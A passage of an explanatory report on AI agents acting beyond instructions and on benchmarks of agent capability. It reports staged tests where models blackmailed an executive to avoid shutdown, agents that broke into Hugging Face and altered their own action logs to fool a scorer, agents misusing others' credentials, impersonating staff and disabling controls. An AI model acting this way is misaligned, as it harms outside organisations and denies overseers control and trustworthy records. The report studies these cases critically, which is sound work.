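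Lewis also describes "Moltspeak", a language whose rules the account void_watcher published openly. The language has separate words for "I" meaning the current session and "I" meaning the model's parameters. void_watcher said it had set up six agents to design it. When others suggested improvements, void_watcher proposed including one in version 0.2, but that version never appeared and the account soon stopped posting.

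### What the public record can establish

Public posts can show what appeared on Moltbook, how often, how quickly, and who replied to whom. In some cases they can also rule out that a person typed them. They usually can't show who chose a subject, because they don't include the owners' prompts or the agents' private files. Even so, *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) describes the site's agents as interacting "without human intervention", months after the security breach. The posts alone also can't show that interaction caused a pattern, since agents running on similar models with similar files might write similar things without interacting. Researchers could test this by comparing otherwise identical agents with and without access to the feed.

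Some of the consequences didn't depend on who wrote the posts. Brach and colleagues found passwords and access keys in public posts. *When Agents Talk* (2026) identifies 74 classes of malicious activity on the site. A cryptocurrency token associated with the excitement rose by 1,800 per cent, though the rise reflects what people believed about the agents more than what the agents could do.

Moltbook posts could also affect later models if developers train on them. Brach and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the posts. Its score on a test of truthfulness fell from 36.6 to 18.7 per cent in the most heavily trained version. Training it just as heavily on a similar amount of Reddit text lowered the score to 21.4 per cent, so most of the drop wasn't specific to text written by agents.

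## Staged tests and real incidents of agents exceeding their instructions

On Moltbook, researchers often couldn't tell whether an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In a staged test, they write the instructions themselves, put a model in an invented situation and count how often it does something harmful that nobody asked for. In 2026, AI companies and testers disclosed cases in which agents under evaluation had acted against real organisations. One case left a record of what more than a thousand agents did.

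### The blackmail tests

The best-known staged test comes from Anthropic. Willison's *Agentic Misalignment* quotes an early version from the company's safety report on Claude Opus 4. The model read emails implying that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair, and it often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. In June 2025, Anthropic published a fuller study, also called *Agentic Misalignment*, which ran similar tests on 16 models from several companies.

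In the main version, the model handled email for a fictional company and had the goal of making American industry more competitive. The emails it read showed that the company was dropping that goal, that an executive would shut the model down that afternoon, and that the executive was having an affair. Nobody suggested using this information. Anthropic ran the scenario 100 times with each model and counted the attempts at blackmail.

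| Model | Runs with attempted blackmail |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |

VentureBeat reports blackmail rates of 65 to 96 per cent for the leading models. These rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, because Anthropic designed the situation to make blackmail attractive. Fortune (2025) reports that the company deliberately limited the models' choices, and that the models would normally refuse harmful requests. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, no model blackmailed anyone. The blackmail therefore depended on the situation, but this control doesn't show what a threatened model would do if it had a reasonable alternative, such as objecting to a manager.

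The plot also seems contrived, since the model finds both the threat and the means of stopping it in the same inbox. A model trained on many thrillers might just be continuing the story. To check for this, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was real. The model attempted blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it said it was in a test. If it had been blackmailing people because it recognised the plot as fiction, the rate should have been higher in the runs it called tests.

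The gap could also mean that tests understate what models would do in real use. But the model sorted the runs into the two groups itself, rather than researchers assigning them at random. It may have been more likely both to suspect a test and to avoid blackmail in runs that opened with cautious reasoning. Both rates are also far below 96 per cent, which suggests that the extra question changed the model's behaviour. Researchers could get a clearer answer by leaving the question out and varying how realistic the scenario is.

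### The comparison with ape-language research

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. Scheming means pursuing misaligned goals covertly and strategically. The paper comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models.

In the ape language research, a chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan, and admirers thought she had invented a name for it. She may only have been naming the water and the bird separately. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later studied film of another chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and found that Nim's teachers had often prompted his signs or made similar ones just before he did.

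Summerfield and colleagues think research on scheming risks the same mistakes. They say researchers attribute human traits to models too readily, rely on anecdotes and lack a strong theory of what they are looking for. They also object to experiments with weak controls and to loaded words that imply a motive the evidence doesn't establish. They recommend continuing the research more rigorously.

The blackmail study is harder to dismiss as anecdote than most, because it reports rates over repeated runs and includes a control. Its vocabulary is harder to defend. "Blackmail" fairly describes an email threatening to expose someone unless he cancels a shutdown, but Benjamin Wright, who co-wrote the study, also attributed motives to such a system, telling VentureBeat that it acts against its company "to preserve itself or accomplish what it thinks it should do." Anthropic tried to separate these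 motives and found that some models resorted to blackmail when the emails threatened replacement without any conflict over goals. However, shutting down an email agent also ends its work, so a model pursuing only that work would still have a reason to resist.

An executive who received the email would be in trouble whatever the model's motive. The motive matters more for predicting when a model will resist shutdown. A model that protects itself might resist any shutdown, whereas a model completing a story might resist only when the situation looked like a story.

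### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that measures what agents can do, and one from Redwood Research spend six days on its premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found.

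The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each had to break into a practice program through one specified flaw and bring back a "flag", data proving it had succeeded. The instructions said that an agent using any other method would fail. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone, and gave some of them enough budget to run for days. About 95 per cent of those involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI calls "highly persistent", and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. OpenAI had switched off GPT-5.6 Sol's anti-hacking filters for the test. ExploitGym's developers estimate that they unintentionally made 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks impossible to solve through the specified flaw.

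| Date in July | Events |
|---|---|
| 4–6 | Heavy use by agents causes an outage in an internal OpenAI system. OpenAI investigates, pauses some evaluations and replaces the system, which erases an earlier set of messages between agents. |
| 7 | OpenAI restarts its experiments. |
| 8 | An agent with an impossible task leaves a request for help where other agents can read it. Within three hours, 53 agents have posted 1,188 messages. |
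| 9 | A new agent with the same task and a larger budget takes over the first one's notes and starts assigning work. |
| 10 | An agent obtains working Hugging Face credentials and shares them. |
| 11 | Hundreds of agents drop other projects and join the attack. |
| 12 | Many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stop at the same moment, for reasons METR couldn't determine. |
| 13 | Hugging Face locks out the agents that remain. |

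About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. By then they had private records and code from Hugging Face.

The agents did all this to pass the test. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the flags without using the intended flaws. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would check the record of their work and reject flags obtained this way. They spent days looking for a way to fool the scorer, and broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have submitted their flags on the first day and passed.

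This looks like the reward hacking that reinforcement learning can produce, but on a much larger scale. METR's agreement with OpenAI didn't cover how training led to it.

### Whether the agents worked as a group

Unlike the agents in the naming game, which could only pick a letter, these agents divided up their work. METR estimates that one coordinator sent about 10 per cent of all assignments while it was active. The investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator. The agents adopted shared terms such as HOLD and VETO to avoid interfering with one another, but they also had conflicts and duplicated work.

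Some agents put their own tasks at risk to get information for the other agents. One might volunteer to disable its own practice program to see what happened, knowing it would almost certainly fail its task if the experiment didn't work. Others sought out agents with little budget left and pressed them to take part. One of these recruiters argued that the agent it contacted had no score left to lose.

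These experiments are good evidence of group-level behaviour, because an agent that wrecks its own run can't benefit from what the others learn. METR believes the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent could not have reached alone, but it didn't test this by giving one agent the group's total budget, as Kim and colleagues did in their laboratory comparisons. It also says it is hard to tell how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer in the period METR studied.

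Working together may even have made the outcome worse. Agents warned newcomers not to look at the flags because they believed that seeing one would ruin their scores. An agent that missed the warnings might have submitted its flag and passed. The group spread this mistaken belief efficiently, and no agent ran the simple test that would have disproved it.

Chance probably played a part in starting the exchange. If 20,000 agents are running and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaving a message for the others, the probability that at least one will do so is about 86 per cent. The others then only have to notice the message. The real chance was probably higher, because another agent had started a separate exchange about five hours earlier, and the agent that started the main one did not know about it.

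Training is a more serious rival explanation. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. An agent with that training could have treated a stranger's message as an ordinary work assignment. The collaboration would then be partly a learned behaviour that carried over to a setting where OpenAI didn't want it, though it would still be unrequested in this test.

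Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent joined it. In their written reasoning, they often recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they expected it to help their "peers". At least one agent refused because it considered the activity malicious.

### How far to trust the record

The number of messages is the most secure part of METR's account. The investigators took a random sample of 100 messages, looked for the actions that had written them, and concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the traffic. Who did what, and why, is less certain. There were about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, read most of the material.

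METR says its AI assistants made mistakes that it didn't notice for some time, including missing a large amount of data behind an early chart. The assistants also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. METR worries that their summaries made the agents look better intentioned, or more impressive and better coordinated, than they were.

Some agents had also interfered with the evidence. At least 20 per cent showed interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent did so at least once. All the alterations METR found were small, obvious experiments, but a more skilful one would have been harder to find. In the cases METR saw, the agents' stated purpose was always to deceive the automated scorer, not a person, but an altered record would mislead people as well.

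OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. METR states that, except where it says otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions was removed.

### Agents that acted alike on Tencent's cloud

Thousands of similar actions by AI agents don't necessarily mean that the agents are coordinating. In October 2026, the research group Swarmchasers reported on agents running on the cloud service of the Chinese company Tencent. The Indian Express' *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* reports that the group counted 2,818 attempts to get information from Amap, a map service owned by Alibaba, between 28 September and 8 October. Tencent said it had been using the agents to evaluate other companies' models and had found no evidence of deliberate targeting or coordination.

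TechRadar's *'Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior'* describes agents given harmless tasks. A typical one asked which entrance to Chengdu Zoo most Amap users choose. When Amap blocked their automated requests, the agents tried other ways to get the data, some of which used other people's credentials. Most attempts failed. In a snapshot of 2,372 attempts, nearly half ended at an empty page or a login prompt and almost a quarter at a blank tab. But one company's credentials returned real data, and the researchers couldn't tell whose account paid for it.

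As on Moltbook, similar agents could have produced this pattern without interacting. Evidence of coordination would have to show that something one agent learned changed what another did. METR's investigators could trace this by matching messages to the agents that wrote and read them. Swarmchasers mostly saw requests arriving from outside, so it couldn't rule out private communication, and Tencent had an interest in saying there was none.

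Swarmchasers also talked to some of the agents. According to TechRadar's *‘Thanks again for your help!’*, the researchers hid text in a web page offering a service that answered agents' questions. Agents began writing to it on 7 October. One asked for help with map information, declined to describe its own system because of security concerns, and thanked the researchers. The exchange is hard to use as evidence of what the agents would have done alone, because the hidden text contained false claims about the service and the researchers were by this point influencing the agents they were observing. The researchers also couldn't establish which models were running.

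### An experiment that told agents never to stop

Trajectory Labs, an AI safety research company, tested how agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, with the model's built-in protections on, would handle an impossible task. The agents had to find the official answers to problems from FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI, but the problems didn't exist. Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni* reports that the test used ten invented problems and 80 agents. The instructions repeatedly told the agents never to stop or give up.

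TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* describes how this went wrong. On 20 October 2026, about 40 agents began probing Epoch AI's real website for administrators' passwords and private test records. Epoch AI noticed and opened a channel for the agents to write to its staff. In three hours the agents sent 36,411 requests to a decoy Epoch AI had set up, about five a minute per agent. They also sent 487 messages and pretended to be Epoch AI employees in some of them. Trajectory Labs found out by reading its transcripts and warned Epoch AI the next morning.

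The two organisations agreed to continue with a copy of the site, but on 23 October some agents recognised the copy and got back to the original. In later trials with no internet connection, agents tried to disable a fake control that appeared to block their access. They succeeded in all three runs that finished. Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?* reports that Trajectory Labs suspended the tests on 2 November.

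The agents again found a way to leave messages for one another. One agent completed its task on a deliberately insecure copy of the site by using a technique that another had shared. This is the closest case to a repeat of what happened at OpenAI, apparently with a different company's model. The evidence would be stronger if someone else had confirmed which model it was, but Epoch AI says it has not done so.

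Trajectory Labs says that it never told the agents to break into anything or impersonate anyone. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini*, it also accepts that it should have obtained Epoch AI's permission beforehand and had more safeguards in place. But it left the agents no honest way to finish, because an agent that correctly replied "these problems don't exist" would have disobeyed the order never to give up. The press accounts don't mention anyone giving other agents the same impossible task without that order, which would be needed to learn how much the order contributed.

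In an earlier set of incidents, in May 2026, a Gemini model undergoing an evaluation guessed passwords and got into websites that it treated as part of the test. Google's Heather Adkins told the news agency AFP that the model stopped in all three cases, according to Khaleej Times' *Google's Gemini AI carried out cyberattacks, guessed passwords* (2026). Google didn't say what made the model stop or name the organisations, and it discovered the intrusions only in July. If Google's account is right, getting into a real system doesn't always lead to a campaign. But the tasks and instructions probably differed too much for us to conclude anything about the models from the contrast.

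### How often agents exceed their task

Press reports of incidents don't include the number of agents that did the same work and kept to their instructions. AISI provided that number when its own evaluation went wrong, a year after it had published the warning about chimpanzees. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) quotes AISI's account of tests on 25 to 28 July, in which agents with their safety filters off made unsuccessful attempts against real people and organisations. AISI knew of no resulting harm.

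AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs of two hacking challenges. All 19 came from 10 runs, so the agent went outside the task in about 8 per cent of runs. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4.5 to 14 per cent, even if the runs were independent.

At the same 8 per cent rate, a batch of 50 independent runs would have about a 98 per cent chance of including at least one unsanctioned action. A laboratory that runs thousands of agents should therefore expect some to take actions outside their task.

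The figure is a base rate for hacking tests with filters off, so it would be a poor guide to how agents behave when sorting invoices. It is only loosely comparable even with the Hugging Face incident. The agents that joined the message board made up 6 per cent of the total if OpenAI launched 20,000, and 2.4 per cent if it launched 50,000. But the runs were far from independent, because whether an agent joined depended heavily on whether its task was possible and whether it came across the others.

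The Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao's *中国AI代理被指首现“失控”行为 官方提守牢AI安全底线* mentions a disclosure unrelated to hacking, in which an Anthropic model gave American police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Such a tip can waste detectives' time or direct suspicion at an innocent person.

### Whether "rogue" is the right word

Journalists have described agents in most of these cases as "rogue". The Indian Express reports that Swarmchasers uses the word for agents that act outside their intended scope or complete a task in unintended ways. The second half of that definition is so broad that it could include the tram agent that consulted the town council when the operator's website was down, which most people would call helpful.

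An AI researcher interviewed by Scientific American rejects the word because it can hide the human decisions behind an incident: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Timaite and Castelle similarly worry that the word "agent" lets a company blame its product. People made many of the decisions behind these incidents. OpenAI gave agents impossible tasks and restarted its experiments days after agents had caused an outage. Trajectory Labs told its agents never to give up and didn't ask Epoch AI's permission. Security specialists quoted in Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) said that agents had left their test environments before. They were surprised by how few internal controls the laboratories had for noticing it.

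Negligence explains how the agents were able to reach other organisations, but not why they did so. OpenAI asked its agents to hack a practice program through a specified flaw, and they attacked Hugging Face while acknowledging that this was outside their task. Nobody had asked the agents on Tencent's cloud or at Trajectory Labs to hack anything. A careful operator would have prevented the damage, but the agents would have been just as inclined to try.

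The most alarming reading is that people are losing control of these systems. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that a machine with a fixed objective has reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, because both help with almost any objective. If the machine is capable enough, the people in charge may be unable to correct it. The Hugging Face incident fits part of this argument, since to get a passing score, the agents acquired access that nobody had given them. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) adds that after the agents lost their first means of communication, they found another within two days.

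Other parts fit less well. Some agents gave up their own runs for the others, which is hard to reconcile with a drive for self-preservation. Hugging Face was able to shut the agents out once it acted. OpenAI failed to notice in time, which for several days had much the same effect as being unable to stop them. Better monitoring would help, as long as the agents don't learn to falsify what the monitors read, which some were already trying to do.

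Pursuit of a goal without effective limits explains more of the evidence. The agents were trying to get a passing score, a zoo entrance or a set of answers, and treated obstacles as problems to solve. Axios summarises dozens of incidents in much the same way, with people setting the objective and agents improvising the means. This is less sinister than a machine with its own plans, but clearer instructions may not be enough to prevent it. OpenAI's agents had a written limit on their methods and put great effort into getting round it.

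Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a group that studies scheming, told Scientific American that similar behaviour in agents from several developers suggests the problem is hard to fix. He said the companies have billions of dollars at stake in preventing it and still can't. They also have a commercial reason to make agents persistent, because customers want an agent that can work around a broken server. Training that rewards this persistence may also make agents more likely to exceed their instructions.

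Researchers could distinguish between some of these explanations by giving the same model solvable and impossible tasks, with and without an accepted way to report that a task can't be done, and counting how often it exceeded its limits. If it stopped exceeding them once it could report an impossible task without penalty, better test design would solve much of the problem. Otherwise, the training would be the more likely cause. Outside researchers can't run this experiment on the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

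## Benchmarks of how long and how reliably agents work

Incidents show what agents did in particular runs, but someone deciding whether to give agents real work also needs to know which tasks they can complete and how often they succeed. The best-known measure is the time horizon from METR, the nonprofit whose staff investigated the Hugging Face attack. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model running as an agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 and 3 hours for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

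A three-hour horizon means that an agent succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a person three hours. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) points out that it doesn't mean the agent can work unattended for three hours. The agent might need ten minutes or a whole day, and the calculation doesn't include that time.

### From timed engineers to a curve

The time horizons on METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* are based on estimates of how long each task takes a human expert. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR gets these estimates. The suite has 228 tasks, such as writing a function or training a classifier, and a program marks each result. Software engineers make timed attempts at each task, typically about four in total, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If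 one engineer needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours. For 29 per cent of tasks, METR had no valid measurements, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

The agent then attempts each task several times, and the marking program records success or failure. METR fits a curve to the results:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time the task takes a human. A higher α means a more capable agent, and a higher β means success falls faster as tasks get longer. At the 50 per cent horizon the left side is zero, which gives log₂ t = α/β. At 80 per cent the left side is ln 4, so log₂ t = (α − ln 4)/β. METR gives each task in a large family less weight because some tasks are closely related.

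Claude Opus 4.5 held the time-horizon record when METR first measured it in late 2025, though newer models have long since passed it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives its horizons as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success and 27 minutes at 80 per cent. These two points determine the whole curve. The two lengths are about 3.4 doublings apart, so β is 1.39/3.42, or about 0.41, which means the odds of success fell by about a third each time the task doubled in length.

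| Length of task for a person | Chance that Opus 4.5 succeeds, from the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

On this curve, the success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer. An agent with a 50 per cent horizon of five hours would have succeeded on about one 16-hour task in three and failed more than a quarter of one-hour tasks. The same formula puts its 99 per cent horizon, the length of task it would complete 99 per cent of the time, at about seven seconds. That figure is only a rough guide because it depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve, but it shows that a 50 per cent horizon is of little use to a company that can't tolerate mistakes.

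### The top of the scale

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest 50 per cent horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20 per cent chance that it would be below 15 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecast much too conservative. She didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, because its 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, going from 5.3 to 66 hours would take more than a year.

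To find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the agent usually fails, and it was running out of them. In January, METR (2026) had enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. But *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that only five of those 31 have measured completion times. The other 26, which matter most for measuring the best models, rely on estimates.

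In May, Claude Mythos Preview reached the upper edge of the range, at roughly 16 hours, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. METR leaves models above 16 hours out of its trend lines.

Cheating made the figures even harder to interpret. In June 2026, METR's 50 per cent horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model had cheated. Counting those runs as successes rather than failures raises the estimate, and the shallow curve of success rate against task length magnifies the difference. If Sol's curve had the same slope as Opus 4.5's, an increase in the success rate on eleven-hour tasks from 50 to about 75 per cent would raise the horizon from 11.3 to 71 hours.

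How best to score a run in which the model cheated depends on what the score is for. An employer would count the run as a failure, or worse, since someone has to discover the cheating. For a researcher measuring what the model is able to do, counting the run as a failure would understate its ability if it could have solved the task honestly, and counting it as a success would overstate its ability if it cheated because it was stuck. Researchers could separate the two cases by closing the loophole and running the same tasks again.

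### Whether human time measures difficulty

METR's curve assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for an agent by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested this in October 2026 on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced log₂ t in the formula with a flexible function f(log₂ t), shared by all the models, which can only rise or stay level but is otherwise free to bend. In their fuller version, each task also has its own difficulty:

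θ = f(log₂ t) + family effect + individual effect

The individual effect allows one two-hour task to be harder for agents than another. The statisticians' curves predicted held-out data better than METR's did.

One analysis found that difficulty hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rises in nearly a straight line outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Much of the rise from GPT-4's 4 minutes to o1's 40 minutes was within the 2-to-30-minute range, so that part of the time-horizon chart probably exaggerates how much the models improved. The later rise to several hours doesn't have this problem.

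Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. The method doesn't use release dates to fit the curves, so it doesn't build in the trend. They also found that the time a task takes humans is, overall, a good guide to how difficult it is for agents. Their data can't show whether the straight line continues beyond the longest tasks in the suite.

Witkin goes much further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, because METR chose unrealistic tasks and timed a small, biased sample of people.

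Errors in the human times matter little if they are proportionally the same for short and long tasks. In notes on the measure's limits, METR (2026) estimates that different conventions for timing people could change a horizon by a factor of more than 1.25. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 1.25 equals less than six weeks of progress. If every human time were double the true value, correcting them would delay each milestone by four months but would not change the growth rate. The growth rate would be wrong only if the proportional error changed with task length, for example if experts overestimated long tasks more than short ones. METR can't rule that out while it relies on estimates for 26 of its 31 longest tasks.

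Unrealistic tasks are a more serious problem. METR's tasks have clear goals and need little background knowledge, and mistakes seldom have serious consequences. METR rates tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness" found in real work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that the average task has 3.2 of them and none has more than eight. Correcting the human times would not show how agents perform on messier work, or whether they are improving at it at the same rate.

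Long projections depend on both the trend and the tasks. The Customer Is the Builder extends METR's trend to a working month of 167 hours and a working year of 2,000 hours, and calls the dates an extrapolation rather than a forecast that agents will replace products. If task length starts at 16 hours and doubles every four months, it would reach a working month in 13 or 14 months and a working year in 28. Cotra puts the trend from 2019 to 2025 at a little less than two doublings a year. At about that rate, with a doubling every six and a half months, reaching the same lengths would take 22 and 45 months.

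### Work that a program can't mark

Tidy tasks can overstate how well agents do real work, partly because of how agents are trained. If a program can mark a task, developers can use similar tasks for reinforcement learning. METR observes that an automatically marked benchmark can avoid overestimating real-world performance only if its tasks are more realistic than those AI companies train on. Otherwise, agents will tend to be best at the kind of work the benchmark contains.

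METR responded on 20 November 2026 with an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that METR added more open-ended tasks and some that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some abilities were still improving exponentially. The article gives the original plot's doubling time as four months, which would multiply the horizon by eight in a year.

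Models did worse when they had to use judgement. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Another task was to design new AI evaluations, as METR's own staff do in their jobs, and METR's researchers marked the results. Newsroom America reports that METR's employees considered none of the designs useful, but also that newer models such as Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The two statements may refer to different standards, since a design can be competent without being one that METR would want to use.

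Judgement is hard to train, and progress on it is hard to measure. A program can run a piece of code in seconds, but people may need months to learn whether a research direction was good. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a related gap on tasks that the company's own employees assign, with agents completing 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam takes such figures as evidence that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly overestimate what agents can do in real research.

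METR has also tried measuring work in money. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper below that budget, and the person is cheaper above it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a first trial on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Competitors had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each further 1 per cent reduction.

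Six models started from an advanced entry and could each spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1 and 1.5 per cent, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise. The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. METR regards its figure for human costs as very uncertain, and a single competition can't represent research in general. But unlike a pass mark, the trial counts the money an agent spends on every unproductive experiment.

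### Reliability across repeated runs

Two agents with the same 50 per cent success rate can be very different. Suppose one has an even chance of completing any task on each attempt, while the other always completes half the tasks and never completes the rest. If the second agent's failures are spread evenly over all task lengths, the two agents also have identical time-horizon curves. Retrying each task once raises the first agent's success rate to 75 per cent, provided someone can recognise the right answer, but doesn't help the second agent. However, a manager could give the second agent only the tasks it always completes.

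Only repeated runs of the same task can distinguish these agents. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) makes a similar argument about when failures occur during a task. If an agent had the same risk of failure in every minute of work, as in the earlier calculation with equal risk at each step, its success rate should fall more steeply with task length than METR finds. Opus 4.5 would have about a 10 per cent chance of success on 16-hour tasks instead of 33 per cent. The shallower curve could mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it progresses, or that tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. The curve alone can't distinguish these explanations, so the paper uses METR's records of repeated runs, but it warns that the data don't verify its method's assumptions.

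*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) assessed 15 models on two benchmarks, using 12 measures grouped under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The approach was borrowed from aviation and nuclear engineering, where acceptable average performance isn't enough.

One of their measures of consistency is the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the agent completes the task. An agent scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. An agent that completes a task in either 80 or 20 per cent of runs scores 0.36 on it. The measure is useful alongside accuracy but misleading without it, since a program that did nothing would fail every time and still score 1.

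To measure robustness, they changed the conditions and divided the new success rate by the original one, capping the ratio at 1. They made tools fail, rearranged the data that a tool returned, or reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. For example, a customer who writes "end my plan" should get the same result as one who writes "cancel my subscription". The tram agent that found another source when a website failed would do well on the tool-failure test.

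Predictability means that an agent's stated confidence is a good guide to whether it has succeeded, which helps a user decide which results to check. Rabanser and colleagues measure it with the Brier score, here 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the agent's confidence and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent that succeeds 60 per cent of the time scores 0.67 if it always reports 90 per cent confidence, and 0.76 if it always reports 60 per cent.

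Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose much faster than the overall reliability score. This finding is stronger than it first appears, because reliability improved only slightly even though one of its three components uses the Brier score, which partly rewards accuracy. An agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time and reports 90 per cent confidence scores 0.91, higher than an equally well-calibrated agent that succeeds 60 per cent of the time. But the study used only two benchmarks and appeared in February 2026, so it doesn't cover models released since.

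The overall score leaves out safety because averaging would hide rare disasters. Under the paper's formula, an agent that causes the most severe harm in 1 per cent of tasks still scores 0.99 for safety. One of the paper's examples is an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

How much inconsistency matters depends on the job. An agent that fails in a tenth of its runs would be a poor choice for the payroll move described earlier. But a mathematician looking for a proof could run it twice and, if the runs were independent, get at least one correct proof 99 per cent of the time. This makes it difficult to predict economic effects from a single success rate.

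### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index reflects the economy more closely because it uses work that clients once paid for. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation, data analysis and game development. They represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, an average of at least 25 hours each. An agent has to complete the whole project, and human evaluators compare the result with what a paid professional produced. The score, called the automation rate, is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good.

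When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced its benchmark, the best score was 2.5 per cent. By July 2026 the best score was more than six times as high, according to both *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) and The Decoder.

| Agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Best agent at launch, October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with the Claude Cowork scaffold | 4.17% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
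| Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |

Scores are rising fast but are still far below what one might expect from METR's curves. METR gave Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours. If its curve had the same slope as Opus 4.5's, it would succeed on nearly 40 per cent of 25-hour tasks, about ten times its score here. Messier work is only one possible reason for the gap. METR's tasks are mostly software, whereas many of the freelance projects involve images, sound or 3D models. The projects are also graded by evaluators who ask whether a client would accept the work, which may be a stricter test than checking an output with a program.

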